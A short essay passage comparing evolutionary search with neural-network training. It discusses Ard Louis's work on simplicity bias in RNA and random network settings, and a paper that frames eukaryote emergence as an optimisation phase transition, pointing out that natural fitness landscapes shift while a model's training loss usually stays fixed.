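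Ard Louis and his colleagues make a narrower case that is easier to test. They applied the same bound on complex outputs to RNA and to neural networks, and found that random settings mostly give simple results in both. This similarity doesn't depend on the search method, but we also can't use it to predict effects that do, such as the advantage of gradient descent over guessing.

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* describes evolution as a gigantic optimisation search, but concedes that evolution does not strictly provide solutions. A model's designers choose its training loss and usually keep it fixed, whereas fitness in nature depends on other organisms and on an environment that the population may change. A second run of evolution may therefore have no fixed landscape to search.
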